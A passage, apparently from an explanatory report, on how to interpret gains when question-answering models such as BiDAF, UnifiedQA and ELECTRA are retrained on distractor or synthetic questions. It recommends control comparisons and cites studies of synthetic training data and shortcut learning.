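| Much better | About the same | The original training data lacked such examples |
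| About the same | About the same | The model has a weakness that these examples can't fix |
| Better or not | Worse | The two sets conflict, perhaps because one contains misleading patterns |

After training on only 400 distractor examples, BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap between its scores on original SQuAD questions and on questions with distractors, but its score on the original questions fell. On a test of numerical reasoning, one model closed the whole gap after training on just 100 examples. It had probably not learned arithmetic, because a program with three simple rules could score over 80% on the same test.

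A stable score on the original benchmark doesn't rule out that the model has learned a trick, so the developer also needs tests from another generator. Jia and Liang's retrained model would appear to belong in the first row because its SQuAD score hardly changed. But they had mixed the distractor examples with the original training data, which probably kept the model from forgetting how to answer ordinary questions.

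For UnifiedQA-v2-small, four comparisons would make CQ²A's result much easier to interpret:

- CQ²A questions about passages that the training set did not use.
- The datasets' own human-written questions. Yes/no questions and SQuAD2's unanswerable ones matter most, because CQ²A generates few if any of either, and the model may have forgotten how to handle them.
- Tests from QAQA, or questions that a different language model wrote.
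- A second copy of the model, trained for just as long on human-written questions, to show how much of the gain comes from extra training of any kind.

Studies of synthetic training data have run some of these controls, with encouraging results. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, the researchers paid people to write questions that would defeat a model. The error rate was 17.6% for a model trained on human-written questions and 8.8% for one also trained on synthetic questions. The synthetic questions also raised scores on nine of twelve other datasets. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) studies the related task of finding the text that supports an answer. Models trained on synthetic examples consistently beat models trained on human-labelled ones on datasets that were new to both.

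Training on generated questions can improve a system's performance on human-written ones. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) adds that synthetic questions help reading comprehension substantially when researchers filter them first. CQ²A also filters its questions, but the successful studies generated theirs to be good training data, and CQ²A's developers have not shown that its tests work equally well for training.

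Real improvements may also be much smaller than the falls in the retraining experiments. Wang and Lee retrained ELECTRA-small on five human-written datasets, with no distractor tests in the training data, and gave less weight to questions that a model could answer using a shortcut. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 52.8% to 55.0% on one set of distractor tests, and from 78.1% to 79.9% on ordinary SQuAD questions.

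The new model corrected seven of the 100 sorted errors: four of the 61 word-matching errors, three of the 25 numerical errors and none of the 14 entity errors. Because the old model had got all 100 wrong, this sample could show only improvements. A developer should also rerun the tests that the old model passed and count how many the new one fails.
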